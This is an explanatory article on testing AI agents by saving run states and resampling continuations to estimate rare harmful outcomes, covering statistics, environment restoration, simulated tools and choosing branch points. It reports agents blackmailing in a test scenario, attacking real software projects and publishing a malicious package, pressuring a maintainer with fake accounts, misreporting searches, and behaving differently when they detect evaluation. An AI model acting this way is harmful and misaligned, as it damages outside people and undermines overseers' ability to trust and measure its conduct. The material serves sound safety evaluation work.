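# Branching and resampling AI agent runs from intermediate states

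## What branching a run means and what it can measure

Branching is a way of testing AI agents in which a tester stops an agent partway through a task, saves the state of the run, and continues it from there many times. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the continuations differ, and the tester can count how many end in a given outcome, such as a deleted file or a false report. Agent runs are long and expensive, and the behaviour that worries developers most may appear only once in thousands of runs, many steps after the start. Branching lets testers focus their testing near the points in a run where that behaviour can occur.

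### Runs, states and branches

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads a text containing its instructions and everything that has happened so far, then writes an output. If the output includes a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit on time or steps.

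Suppose a user asks an agent to gather holiday photos from several memory cards into one folder. The agent lists the contents of the cards, creates the folder and starts moving files. After its twelfth action, the tool returns a warning that the folder already contains a file called IMG_0042.jpg, because two cameras gave the same name to different pictures. The event of interest is the agent overwriting the old picture, rather than renaming the new file or asking the user what to do.

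A *run* is one complete episode of the agent working on the task, from the request to the final answer. Research papers usually call the record of a run a trajectory. The *state* at a given moment is everything that determines how the run can continue: the text the model sees and the condition of the environment (here, the files on the disk and on the cards). The text alone is not enough, because the agent's next command might return something different if the files were different. If the tester stops the run just after the warning, that state is the *branch point*, the twelve actions before it form the *prefix*, and each new continuation from it is a *branch*. *Resampling* means letting the model generate again from a given state, usually many times. If the agent overwrites the picture in two of 100 sampled branches, the estimated *conditional rate* at that state is 2%.

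### The cost of complete runs

The simpler method is to start the agent from the beginning n times and count the runs that contain the event. If the true rate is p, the count behaves like n tosses of a biased coin, and the observed share has variance p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative standard error, which is the typical size of the error as a fraction of the rate itself:

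relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (np))

At p = 0.001, a thousand runs give a relative error of about 100% and a 37% chance of seeing no event at all. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100,000 runs. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) starts from the square of the same formula and concludes that reasonable precision needs at least on the order of 1/p samples. For a fixed number of runs, the relative error grows without limit as the event gets rarer. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) gives this as the reason for seeking alternatives to plain sampling.

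If an event occurs with probability p per run, the probability of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no events in n runs can use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate. A thousand runs without the event therefore rule out rates above roughly 0.3% at that confidence level. The tester would need about three million such runs to lower the bound to one in a million.

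Estimating the probability of a rare event by sampling complete runs quickly becomes impractical. For *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,048,576 complete stories to get a reference value for how often a small story-writing model turns one innocent opening into a toxic story. They estimated a rate of 1.24 in 100,000, which corresponds to 13 toxic stories, with a relative error of about 28%. Sampling this many stories was feasible because the model has only 33 million parameters and the stories are short, but it is not feasible to run a large agent a million times through a task that takes thousands of actions.

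Rates this low still matter when enough people use a system. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and Liu and colleagues point out that behaviour with a probability of one in a million would then occur thousands of times daily. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) similarly argues that even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen often with more than a billion users running agents continuously.

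### Three quantities and the decisions they inform

Branches can estimate the conditional rate at a state, the overall rate, or the effect of editing a state. The experiments look similar, so it is easy to report one of these quantities as another.

The conditional rate is the probability of an outcome given that a run has reached a particular state. L'Ecuyer and colleagues write it as a function γ(x), the probability of reaching the rare event from state x. Liu and colleagues define the same quantity for a half-written response and call it the prefix value function. It helps a developer decide whether an agent in that state may continue unattended, whether the tool should require confirmation, or whether a retrained model does better where the old one failed. It doesn't measure how often agents reach that state. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in its Frontier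 AI Trends Report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6. Those tests started with sabotage already under way, so a model that did worse on them could still begin sabotage less often.

The overall rate is the share of complete runs, started from the beginning, that end in the event. Developers need it to decide on a release, because multiplying it by the expected number of runs gives the expected number of incidents. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI estimates a similar rate, measured per turn of conversation rather than per complete run. They take recorded conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next response. A grader, which is a language model that classifies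 the responses, then checks for each kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rates per 100,000 turns can inform the release decision. They forecast how often misbehaviour will occur because Williams and colleagues draw the turns uniformly from eligible recent traffic, so common situations count for more than unusual ones. A test set of prompts on which earlier models had failed does not reflect how common each situation is, so to forecast from such a set, they first had to fit a relationship between test results and observed rates across earlier releases.

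To measure the effect of an edit, the tester copies a state, changes one thing in the copy, and samples branches from both versions. The effect is the difference in how often a behavior occurs between the two sets of branches. In the photo task, the tester might add a sentence to the user's request telling the agent not to ask questions. If overwriting then rises from 2% of branches to 12%, the sentence's estimated effect at that state is ten percentage points. These estimates help developers decide what to change in a prompt, a tool or the training, and help incident investigators choose between rival explanations.

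Editing a run can overturn an explanation that looks obvious in the transcript. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a test scenario in which reasoning models blackmail someone, often after writing sentences about their own survival. For each sentence of the written reasoning, they sampled 100 continuations and compared the outcomes with the sentence's content present and absent. Sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on whether blackmail followed, while sentences in which the model formed a plan had a larger effect. These results don't measure how often models blackmail, because they come only from reasoning that had ended in blackmail.

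### How conditional rates add up to the overall rate

One identity links the conditional rate to the overall rate:

P(event) = E[P(event | state at the branch point)]

The E denotes an average over complete runs. If we started the agent from the beginning a great many times, stopped each run at its branch point, and recorded the true conditional rate at the state it had reached, the average of those rates would be the overall rate. A run that ends without reaching a branch point counts as one if the event occurred and zero if it did not. The identity is the law of total probability, which groups runs by the state they pass through, multiplies each group's share of runs by its rate, and adds the products.

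Suppose that 5% of runs in the photo task get a warning about a duplicate name, and that a tester branches at the first such warning. Suppose also that the agent overwrites a picture in 2% of the continuations from every such state, and never does so in runs without a warning. The overall rate is then 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. With 2,000 complete runs, the tester would see two overwritten pictures on average, with a relative error of about 71%. The tester could instead start 1,000 runs from the beginning, reach about 50 warnings, and sample 20 branches from each. The resulting 1,000 branches, all shorter than a full run, would contain about 20 overwritten pictures, and the relative error would drop to about 26%. The gain is smaller when the conditional rate varies a lot between states, because 50 states then represent that variation poorly.

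To estimate the overall rate of bad outcomes, the average across states has to weight each state by how often runs reach it. A tester who branches only from states that look alarming will get a rate higher than the overall one unless importance weights correct for the selection. For the same reason, a state from which 90% of branches end badly adds very little to the overall rate if only one run in ten million passes through it.

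The rule that sets the branch point may use only what has happened so far in the run. Probabilists call a moment chosen by such a rule a stopping time. Examples are "after the fiftieth action" and "the first time the tool reports a duplicate name". L'Ecuyer and colleagues branch at the first moment a numerical score of the state reaches a set level. The probability of reaching the next level is then an average over the states in which runs first enter the current one, and multilevel splitting multiplies these probabilities together.

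Testers often work from finished transcripts, so they may choose states by a rule that looks ahead, which can bias the average. "The riskiest state in each run" is such a rule, because nobody can identify that state until the run is over. In the photo task, 0.1% of runs overwrote a picture, and their riskiest state is the overwriting itself, where the conditional rate is one. Another 4.9% of runs got the warning and handled it well. Their riskiest state is the warning, and fresh branches from it still go wrong 2% of the time. The average is therefore 0.001 + 0.049 × 0.02, almost twice the true rate of 0.001. The error arises because the rule selects the warning in those runs only after seeing that they ended well, and the new branches then allow them to end badly. Branches from a state chosen with hindsight still give a sound estimate of the conditional rate at that state, but that estimate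 cannot go into the average.

### From particle physics to language models

The idea comes from the study of radiation. In *Particle histories for plane slabs*, a preliminary account for the RAND research organisation, Kahn (1948) described how to use random sampling to estimate how much radiation passes through a shield. A good shield lets very few particles through, so a simulation that follows particles one at a time spends nearly all its computation on those that never get across. In 1951 Kahn and Theodore Harris described a remedy. Whenever a particle passes into a more important region, the simulation replaces it with two copies, each with half the weight, and follows them independently. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues quote this description as the essence of the method in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*.

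Engineers later used splitting to study computers that must rarely fail and telecommunications networks whose buffers must rarely overflow. Plain simulation of such systems can easily misjudge a small probability by orders of magnitude, as Glasserman and colleagues note. In 1991 Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano published a version called RESTART, which copies a simulation each time it crosses a threshold on the way to failure. By 2006 researchers had also used splitting to estimate how often two aircraft would come too close in an air traffic model. L'Ecuyer and colleagues contrast splitting with importance sampling, the other main technique for rare events, which changes the probabilities that drive the system and corrects for the change afterwards. Splitting leaves those probabilities unchanged. For an agent, this means that every branch from an unedited state is a continuation the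 tested model could have produced by itself.

Several papers applied these methods to language models in 2026. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, from July, builds an estimator on adaptive splitting, which sets its levels during the simulation. In October, Liu and colleagues adapted the weighted ensemble, a relative of splitting that Huber and Kim introduced for physical simulations in 1996. Liu's group tested it on single responses, where the prefix is only text and is trivial to copy.

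Branching an agent's run also requires copying its environment. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for two simple test beds, Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and BabyAI, in which an agent follows instructions in a small grid world. Some runs begin at the start of the task and others at saved intermediate states. These restarts are meant to make training more efficient, and the saved states come only from runs that succeeded. Because the states are chosen after the outcome is known, the success rate from those restarts would not give the overall success rate.

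## Saving a state and resuming from it

A saved Sokoban state is little more than the positions of the player and the boxes, so a program can copy it perfectly. An agent with a command line and internet access works with files, running programs and other people's servers, and a tester can copy only some of these. If the copy is missing something, the branches start from a slightly different state than the original run reached, and the conditional rate applies to that state, not the original.

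### What a saved state must contain

The model's side of the state is the complete request that produced its next output. It includes the messages and tool results so far, the descriptions of the available tools, and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. If the tester rebuilds the request with a newer system prompt, the instruction that caused or prevented the event may be missing. The state also includes the exact model version, the temperature (which controls how random the choice of words is) and the reasoning effort. Changing any of these shifts the probabilities that the branches are meant to estimate.

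Many models also write reasoning before each action that users do not see. If this reasoning is missing when a run resumes, the model still has its earlier actions but not the plans behind them. In the photo task, the agent may have decided ten steps earlier to check every duplicate by eye, and recorded that decision only in its reasoning. Providers limit what testers can do with this text. According to *Resampling & Replay*, part of the documentation for AgentLens, an open-source tool for re-running agents, Anthropic's interface attaches a cryptographic signature to each block of reasoning and rejects any request in which the text has changed or the signature is missing. Testers could then resend the reasoning but not edit it. According to another copy of the documentation, reasoning can be edited, and the tool removes the signatures before sending the request. These accounts conflict if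 they describe the same interface, so a trial request is worth sending before planning an experiment on edited reasoning.

Files are the easiest part of the environment to save. If they were saved after the point where the run resumes, the agent finds pictures in the folder before it has moved them there. Restoring only the files loses the running processes, so a half-finished copying job will have stopped, and the agent may start repairing it instead of continuing its task. A database often runs outside the agent's folder, so restoring the folder does not restore it, and a record that the agent read just before the save may be gone. If the clock has jumped three weeks since the last message, login tokens and other credentials may have expired.

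Faults like these can cause the behaviour that the test is meant to detect. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. An agent whose password has stopped working may look for someone else's, and the tester would then count a bad outcome that the restoration caused.

The state also includes outside services and other agents. A reply to an email may have arrived since the original run, and a second agent working on the same photos has its own messages and plans. Unless the tester returns the second agent to the same moment, that agent will refer to events that have not happened in the branch. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) simulate customer-service conversations and save the simulated user's context and the random seed along with the conversation, the agent and its tools.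 A saved seed helps to repeat a run exactly, but independent branches need fresh random numbers because a reused seed could give the same continuation every time.

### Five ways to resume

| Way to resume | What runs in each branch | Cost | Main loss of fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend one model request | The model, once, without tools | One output | Everything after that output |
| Restore a snapshot | The model and real tools | Storage, plus the whole continuation | Anything outside the snapshot |
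| Repeat the recorded tool calls | The old commands, then the model and real tools | Time to rebuild, plus the whole continuation | Commands that behave differently the second time |
| Simulate the tool responses | The tested model and a second model | Outputs from both models | Invented or inconsistent results |
| Restart from a compaction summary | The model with a much shorter text, and real or simulated tools | Less text to process at every step | Details that the summary omits or gets wrong |

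AgentLens can resend a request any number of times without running any tools, if the tester turned on request recording before the original run. In the photo task, sending 100 copies of the request that followed the warning would show how often the next command overwrites the old picture. This would miss an agent that first lists the folder and overwrites the picture three commands later. The tester can also edit an earlier message or tool result before resending the request.

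For longer continuations, AgentLens restores the files and lets the agent use real tools. During the original run, it uses Git to keep a version history of the working folder. To branch at a given turn, it cuts the transcript just before the previous turn's tool results, gives each branch its own copy of the folder, and supplies the recorded results. The model then writes a new output, and its commands run from that point on. The copies share stored data, and the branches can run in parallel. AgentLens adds to the history only on turns when it detects a change to the files, so it restores the nearest entry at or before the chosen turn. Any change it failed to detect would be missing from the branch. Its developers call the feature experimental and warn that it cannot reverse network requests or other changes outside the folder. A snapshot of a whole virtual machine also preserves memory and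 running processes, but it takes more storage and still covers only that machine.

If nobody saved a snapshot, the tester can start a fresh environment and repeat the recorded commands in order, without calling the model. This works only if the commands behave as they did the first time. A command that installs the latest version of a program may now install a newer one, and a command that sends an email will send it again. The tester can compare each result with the recorded one and discard the new environment if they differ. *MCP-Persona* (2026), which builds simulated versions of personal applications, avoids repeating the commands. It infers from the record of a real tool call what data must have existed before the call, and loads that data directly into the simulator.

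Simulated tool responses need no working environment. The tested model writes a command, and a second model uses the command and the history to generate what the real tool might have returned. The digital bank Nubank uses synthetic responses to screen customer-service agents before customers use them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) explains that the agents receive the real descriptions of the bank's tools, but any tool that depends on stored data returns a made-up response in the right format. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. Most of the engineering effort went into integration, and the formats, examples and login arrangements needed constant adjustment to match the live system.

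Restarting from a compaction summary imitates what already happens in long runs. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* to test late stages of a task without running the early ones. They had a language model write 100 scenarios in which an agent is trying to solve a hacking exercise, and most of the scenarios begin with a summary of work that never took place. One summary describes more than 19 hours of failed attempts and mentions a results file with 2,143 rows and the process number of a background script. If the agent opens that file or checks on that script, the simulator has to generate a result consistent with the summary.

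Even a summary produced by compaction during a real run changes the state. Anthropic found this in its 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The investigators paused the longest run, by Claude Mythos 5, at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility stayed near zero for hundreds of actions, then jumped to about 40% right after the run's second compaction. A branch that starts from the summary may therefore behave differently from one that starts a step earlier with the full text.

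### Effects outside the saved environment

UK AISI runs some of its hacking tests with access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one such test in which agents acted against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, the same model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, although PyPI removed it within an hour.

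Restoring the agent's machine would not remove the package from those 15 systems or make the maintainer forget the exchange. Branching with live tools could repeat the attack in every branch, and it would not recreate the original conditions, because PyPI had since deleted the package.

Both investigations therefore used simulated tools. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compacted the UK AISI transcript just before key events and let models continue from the summary for up to 50 turns. They executed none of the tool calls; a simulator without internet access wrote the responses, using information from the original transcripts. When Anthropic sampled continuations of several turns, it had a Claude model write the tool outputs.

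The UK AISI summary, as produced by the standard compaction process, called real people "personas" and described parts of the real environment as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced this wording with neutral language in all their experiments. Their baseline is therefore an edited state, and its branches show how models act after an accurate summary rather than after the original.

### Checking the unedited state first

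Before editing a saved state or comparing models on it, a tester should resample it unchanged with the original model. If the saved state is complete, the original continuation and the new branches come from the same distribution. Comparing the branches with a single original run is a weak test, but it can still expose large faults, such as a missing file that stops every branch. If the original run's action never appears in 100 branches, its probability in the restored state is probably below 3%, by the 3/n rule. In that case, either the original run took an unlikely action or the restoration changed something that affects the model's choice.

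Anthropic had this problem with a second incident, in which an internal research model attacked outside systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When the investigators resampled from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of branches. They concluded that the original ending may have been lucky. The low rate could also be due to imperfect simulation, and one original run is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The model might still have stopped later if the run had continued. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions, but Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent.

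With many recorded runs, the tester can make this check quantitative. The tester cuts each run at a point chosen without looking at what happens later, resamples from there with the same model, and compares the average rate in the branches with the rate in the original continuations. The two should agree up to sampling error, since both estimate the same average over states.

Williams and colleagues used this comparison to find out why some of their GPT-5.4 forecasts had failed. They resampled conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment with GPT-5.4 itself, so neither a different model nor different conversations could explain a gap between the resampled and observed rates. Their worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. They had predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later observed 35.2, about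 21 times as many. Most of the error came from the resampling environment. If that environment had matched the real one, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that sampled the test responses and the software that served real users, which could not have been detected from the conversations themselves. They have since corrected it.

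### How closely simulated tools match real ones

The most direct way to measure a simulator is to compare its responses with those of the real tool. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a grader scores each simulated response on its format, its consistency with earlier states and how well it captures the real tool's behaviour. The simulator has no access to values specific to a particular session, so the grader checks only that these have a valid form and look reasonable. A response can therefore score well and still lead the agent to act differently than the real response would have. *MCP-Persona* found a more easily detected fault in a simpler simulator, which returned generic error messages where the real server gives specific error codes. The paper's own simulators, written as program code, scored about three times as high on two measures of textual similarity. Agents often use error messages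 to decide what to do next, so this difference could matter more than its share of the text suggests.

Errors may also build up over a simulated branch. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests the simulator instead of the agent, cites earlier evidence that language models predict a program's results less accurately when more of its state changes depend on one another. A branch of 50 actions is therefore more suspect than a branch of one or two. Simulation can also make grading less accurate. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model judging whether agents had completed their tasks recognised 96.7% of the successes when the tools were real and 91.3% when they were simulated, while its accuracy on failures stayed at 87.5%.

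Williams and colleagues worked on the harder case of coding agents inside OpenAI, whose runs can involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model loose on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. They therefore gave the simulating model four aids:

- The record of the original run, so that an identical command can return an identical result, including any temporary failure.
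- A copy of the code as it stood at that moment, in which the simulator can execute commands that need no network.
- A searchable collection of real tool calls and responses from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services. These return today's data, however, which may differ from what the original agent saw.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same prefix and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The real continuations came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so differences between the two models could also have helped the judge. A judge reading a finished transcript also cannot test a suspicion by running another command, as an agent can. The comparison of misbehaviour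 rates is more relevant to branching, and its result was also encouraging. The simulated rates were similar to those in the real traffic when GPT-5.4 produced both.

For the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI repeated the judging test with a newer judge, which mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 42.6% of the time. Yet Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so part of the gap may come from Astra itself rather than the simulator. Comparing Astra's simulated runs with its own real traffic would separate the two effects.

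### When the model recognises the simulation

Astra's doubts were much more frequent in the UK AISI tests. Across 100 simulated hacking scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and every other model in fewer than 10%. They therefore left Astra out of their main analysis of the incident and reported its results only in an appendix. An attack by a model that believes its victims are fictional is weak evidence that it would attack real ones, so the measured rate may be too high. The rate may instead be too low if a model suspects a test of its alignment and behaves better than usual. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether newer Claude models attacked less for this reason.

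A model can call its environment fake without having detected a simulation. Mythos 5 called real people simulated during the original incident. When investigators later questioned it, one reason it gave was that the clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. In tests by Souly and colleagues, Astra found a real programming error in a simulated CAPTCHA, but it also dismissed a file's digital fingerprint as fake, wrongly claiming that it had 63 characters instead of 64.

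Discarding every run that mentions a simulation does not leave a clean sample, because a model might have written the same thing on the real internet. Discarding these runs can still serve as a rough check on a comparison. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, the reduction was about 57%.

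Souly and colleagues also tried to make the simulation itself harder to detect. They gave the simulating model small programs for things it tended to get wrong, such as file fingerprints, and warned it about its common mistakes. They also prompted it to go back and write a better response when the tested model noticed an error. This replaces continuations in which the tested model became suspicious, so the finished run is no longer a plain draw from the saved state. If suspicion makes an attack more or less likely, the replacement changes the measured attack rate. Correcting a response before the tested model sees it avoids this problem.

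## Choosing the states to branch from

A tester who can restore any state of a run still has to decide which states to branch from. Sampling 100 branches after every action of a 2,000-action run would mean running 200,000 branches, and for most states, nearly all the branches would end the same way.

### The ideal risk score

The ideal risk score for a state is its true conditional rate. In the photo task, the start of the run would score 0.001, a duplicate-name warning would score 0.02, and a state in which the agent has already overwritten a picture would score 1. The tester would branch where the score has risen but is still below 1, because the event is then more likely but not yet certain.

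Scientists who simulate rare physical events call the conditional rate the committor. In *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models*, Esclapez, Jacques-Dumas and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely the Atlantic's overturning circulation is to collapse in a simplified ocean model. They repeatedly discard the simulated histories with the lowest scores and replace them with copies of higher-scoring ones, which continue with new random noise. A poor score function makes the estimate noisier and can stall the algorithm, but it does not bias the estimate if there are enough simulations.

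The committor is the best score for this method, but it is also what the scientists run the simulation to find. Esclapez and colleagues therefore start with a rough score based on known physics, fit a better one to the simulated histories, and run the simulation again. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) also replaces the unknown committor with an estimate fitted to data.

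Agent testers have the same problem, since measuring the score of even one state takes many branches. In practice they rely on more easily measured signs that a state matters.

### Irreversible actions and fixed intervals

Only some of an agent's actions do lasting harm, such as overwriting a file, sending an email or publishing a package, so a natural place to branch is just before the agent can take one. Branches from there can be short, which leaves little time for errors in simulated tools to build up. A program can often recognise these points from the tools involved.

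In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) describe a state by the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules assign each combination one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. They ran a Claude Sonnet agent 357 times on 40 simulated office and programming tasks and counted how often it moved from one level to another.

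The risk at a given level varied widely between tasks. Under the fitted model, an agent at the mild level in a communication task had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from every level. When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all the tasks, mild states were riskier than critical ones (46.3% against 29.5%), because many of the mild states came from communication tasks. A tester who branched only at critical states would have missed these high-risk mild states. The rates may be too high, because the labelling software could not check whether an email contained private data.

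Branching at fixed intervals requires no judgement about what looks dangerous. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, sampled continuations of coding runs from the start, from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that. Fixed intervals cover stretches that a grader would pass over as harmless, and the choice of states does not depend on how the run ends. But much of the budget goes to routine stretches, and a brief risk can fall between two branch points. In the photo task, the warning arrives after the twelfth action. Branches from the tenth action would rarely reach a warning, and by the fifteenth the agent may already have overwritten the picture.

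### Where a predictor sees rising risk

A learned predictor can direct the budget to states that tend to come before harm. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to stop agents before they do something unsafe. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The paper reduces the agent's situation to three yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination is one state in the model.

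The method counts how often the agent moves from each combination to each of the others in 30 recorded runs of a task. These counts define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain gives the probability that the agent will never reach the unsafe combination, and the monitor intervenes when this probability falls below a chosen threshold.

In driving simulations, a threshold of 0.3 gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation and raised no false alarms. At 0.7, warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also flagged every safe scenario. For household agents, stopping the run whenever the probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 cut unsafe outcomes from 40.63% to 2.60%, but task completion also fell from 59.38% to 10.42%. A tester can use a stricter threshold than a live monitor because a false alarm wastes some branches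 but does not end the task.

The predicted probability is a poor substitute for branching when the event is rare. Wang and colleagues add one imaginary observation of every allowed transition, so that transitions missing from the 30 runs do not get a probability of zero. Suppose a state has two allowed transitions, and the agent left it 28 times without ever taking the unsafe one. The estimated probability of the unsafe transition would be (0 + 1)/(28 + 2), or 3.3%, whether the true rate was 1% or one in a million. The model also omits everything outside its chosen facts, including any plan the agent has written down. The model can still help rank states, as long as the tester measures the conditional rate with branches.

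*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written facts with a small neural network that takes the run so far and the proposed action as input. It produces one score for immediate danger and another for risk that has built up over earlier steps. The second score is more useful for choosing branch points. It is trained to rise as a run approaches its first hazardous action, so it can increase while the agent still has time to change course.

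Some testers ask a language model to flag risky steps. When Dhodapkar and Pishori tried this with Claude Haiku, showing it one action at a time, it caught 52.6% of the runs with violations and falsely flagged 38.2% of the safe ones. Their predictor caught 94.7% and falsely flagged 11.8%. The comparison covered only 72 runs, and a model that reads the whole run up to that point might do better.

### Where repeated samples disagree

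Another sign is disagreement among repeated samples of the next action. If an agent does the same thing every time, branches from that state start out as near-duplicates. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) samples the next action several times, counts how often the agent chooses each tool, and computes the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ p ln p

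Here p is the share of samples in which the agent chose a given tool. The entropy is zero when the agent chooses the same tool in every sample, and it grows as the choices spread out. For example, if the agent responds to the warning in the photo task by renaming the new file in 14 of 20 samples, asking the user in five and overwriting the old picture in one, the entropy is about 0.75. Renaming and overwriting may both be commands sent to the same tool, so counting tool names would hide much of this difference. It is better to group the samples by what the actions would do.

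Testers with access to the model's token probabilities can compute the entropy without extra samples. *Branching Policy Optimization*, a training method from July 2026, calculates it at the start of each step and branches at the steps with the highest values. It keeps branch points at least 64 tokens apart so they do not all fall in the same uncertain passage. *SWE-Replay* (2026) uses a measure that takes even less computation, the number of paragraphs of reasoning the agent wrote at each step, and is more likely to resume coding runs at steps with more paragraphs. It counts paragraphs instead of words because copied code can lengthen the reasoning without adding deliberation.

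Experiments support the idea that the choice of what to do next matters more where the model's samples disagree. *CARL* (2025) resampled the actions of a web-search agent and found that only a small share of them changed the final reward much, and that these occurred in states with higher entropy. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) studied written solutions to mathematics problems, sampling 16 continuations from each place where the entropy jumped sharply and from each place where it hardly rose. The continuations after sharp jumps differed more from one another in text and conclusions.

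Branching at many steps yields little because the agent takes the same action each time. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) replayed the next step four to six times at each of ten points in three coding runs, and the action varied at only five of the ten.

Disagreement between samples is a weaker guide to rare harm. If the agent overwrites the picture in 2% of samples, there is a 67% chance that it never does so in 20 samples. The entropy would then come entirely from the choice between renaming and asking, which are both safe. High entropy could also come from a choice between two harmless ways of listing a folder.

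### Finding a jump by bisection

Bisection measures the conditional rate at a few widely spaced states and then searches between neighbouring states whose rates differ. Shen and colleagues used it to find where coding agents lost their chance of solving a task. They ran an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 programming tasks and selected failed runs from tasks that the agent sometimes solved. They restored each state by rerunning the recorded commands.

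The search had three stages:

1. They sampled eight continuations at each of the fixed points.
2. Where the success rates at neighbouring points differed by at least 25 percentage points, they sampled eight more from the step halfway between them. They kept halving the interval with the larger drop until it spanned a single step.
3. They raised the number of continuations on each side of the largest drop to 32.

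In one run, the success rate fell from 9 of 32 to 0 of 32 at the sixth step, where a search command led the agent to the wrong part of the program. Across 47 failed runs, the largest drop typically came 28% of the way through. In 35 of them, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. If harmful behaviour develops the same way, a tester who branches only right before an irreversible action will often do so after the agent has settled on its plan. However, coding failures are a different kind of event, so the timing may not carry over.

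The same experiment is evidence against letting a grader choose branch points from a finished transcript. Four OpenAI models marked the first mistake in each failed run, and Shen and colleagues tested 95 of the marked steps by running at least 16 continuations from before and after each step. The measured success rate did not drop at 64 of them. Sixteen continuations can miss a small drop, but only four steps showed a drop of 20 percentage points or more. The two newest models also marked mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. The marked mistakes may have been real, but they seldom changed the agent's chance of success.

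Bisection requires many continuations and works best when the success rate changes sharply. It used an average of 331 continuations per run, including about 55 to test the judges. In 30 of the 47 runs, the loss was spread over several steps, so there was no single turning point to find. Shen and colleagues also simulated their search on curves with a known largest drop, and it found the exact step only 28% of the time. Sampling noise explains much of this. With eight continuations at each point and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two points has a standard error of about 25 percentage points, which is as large as the difference that triggers a search.

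Rare harm requires many more branches. At a state where the rate of harm is 2%, a tester needs about 150 branches for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Bisection is therefore most practical once the tester has found a run in which the conditional rate of harm becomes high.

### DIVERT: branching with different user replies

If a user almost always answers the same way, resampling the agent alone will not show how it handles an unusual reply. Nakash and colleagues built DIVERT to look for such cases in customer-service conversations. It changes what the simulated user says and lets the agent respond.

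DIVERT, a method by Nakash and colleagues, begins with several full conversations per task and saves the state before every user message. It branches from the conversations in turn, so failed ones do not get extra branches. For each branch, a language model reads the entire conversation, including tool calls, and picks the user message whose replacement would most change the agent's behaviour without changing the user's goal. A language model then writes three alternative messages, and DIVERT keeps the one least similar to the original, comparing them by numerical representations of their meaning. The conversation resumes from the saved state with the new message, and DIVERT can later branch from the result.

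In one test, a simulated user falsely claimed to have bought travel insurance and asked for a refund. In the original conversation, the agent found no record of the insurance and correctly handed the case to a human. DIVERT replaced the user's vague mention of a receipt with a message that gave a made-up confirmation number. The agent then cancelled the booking even though the records still showed no insurance.

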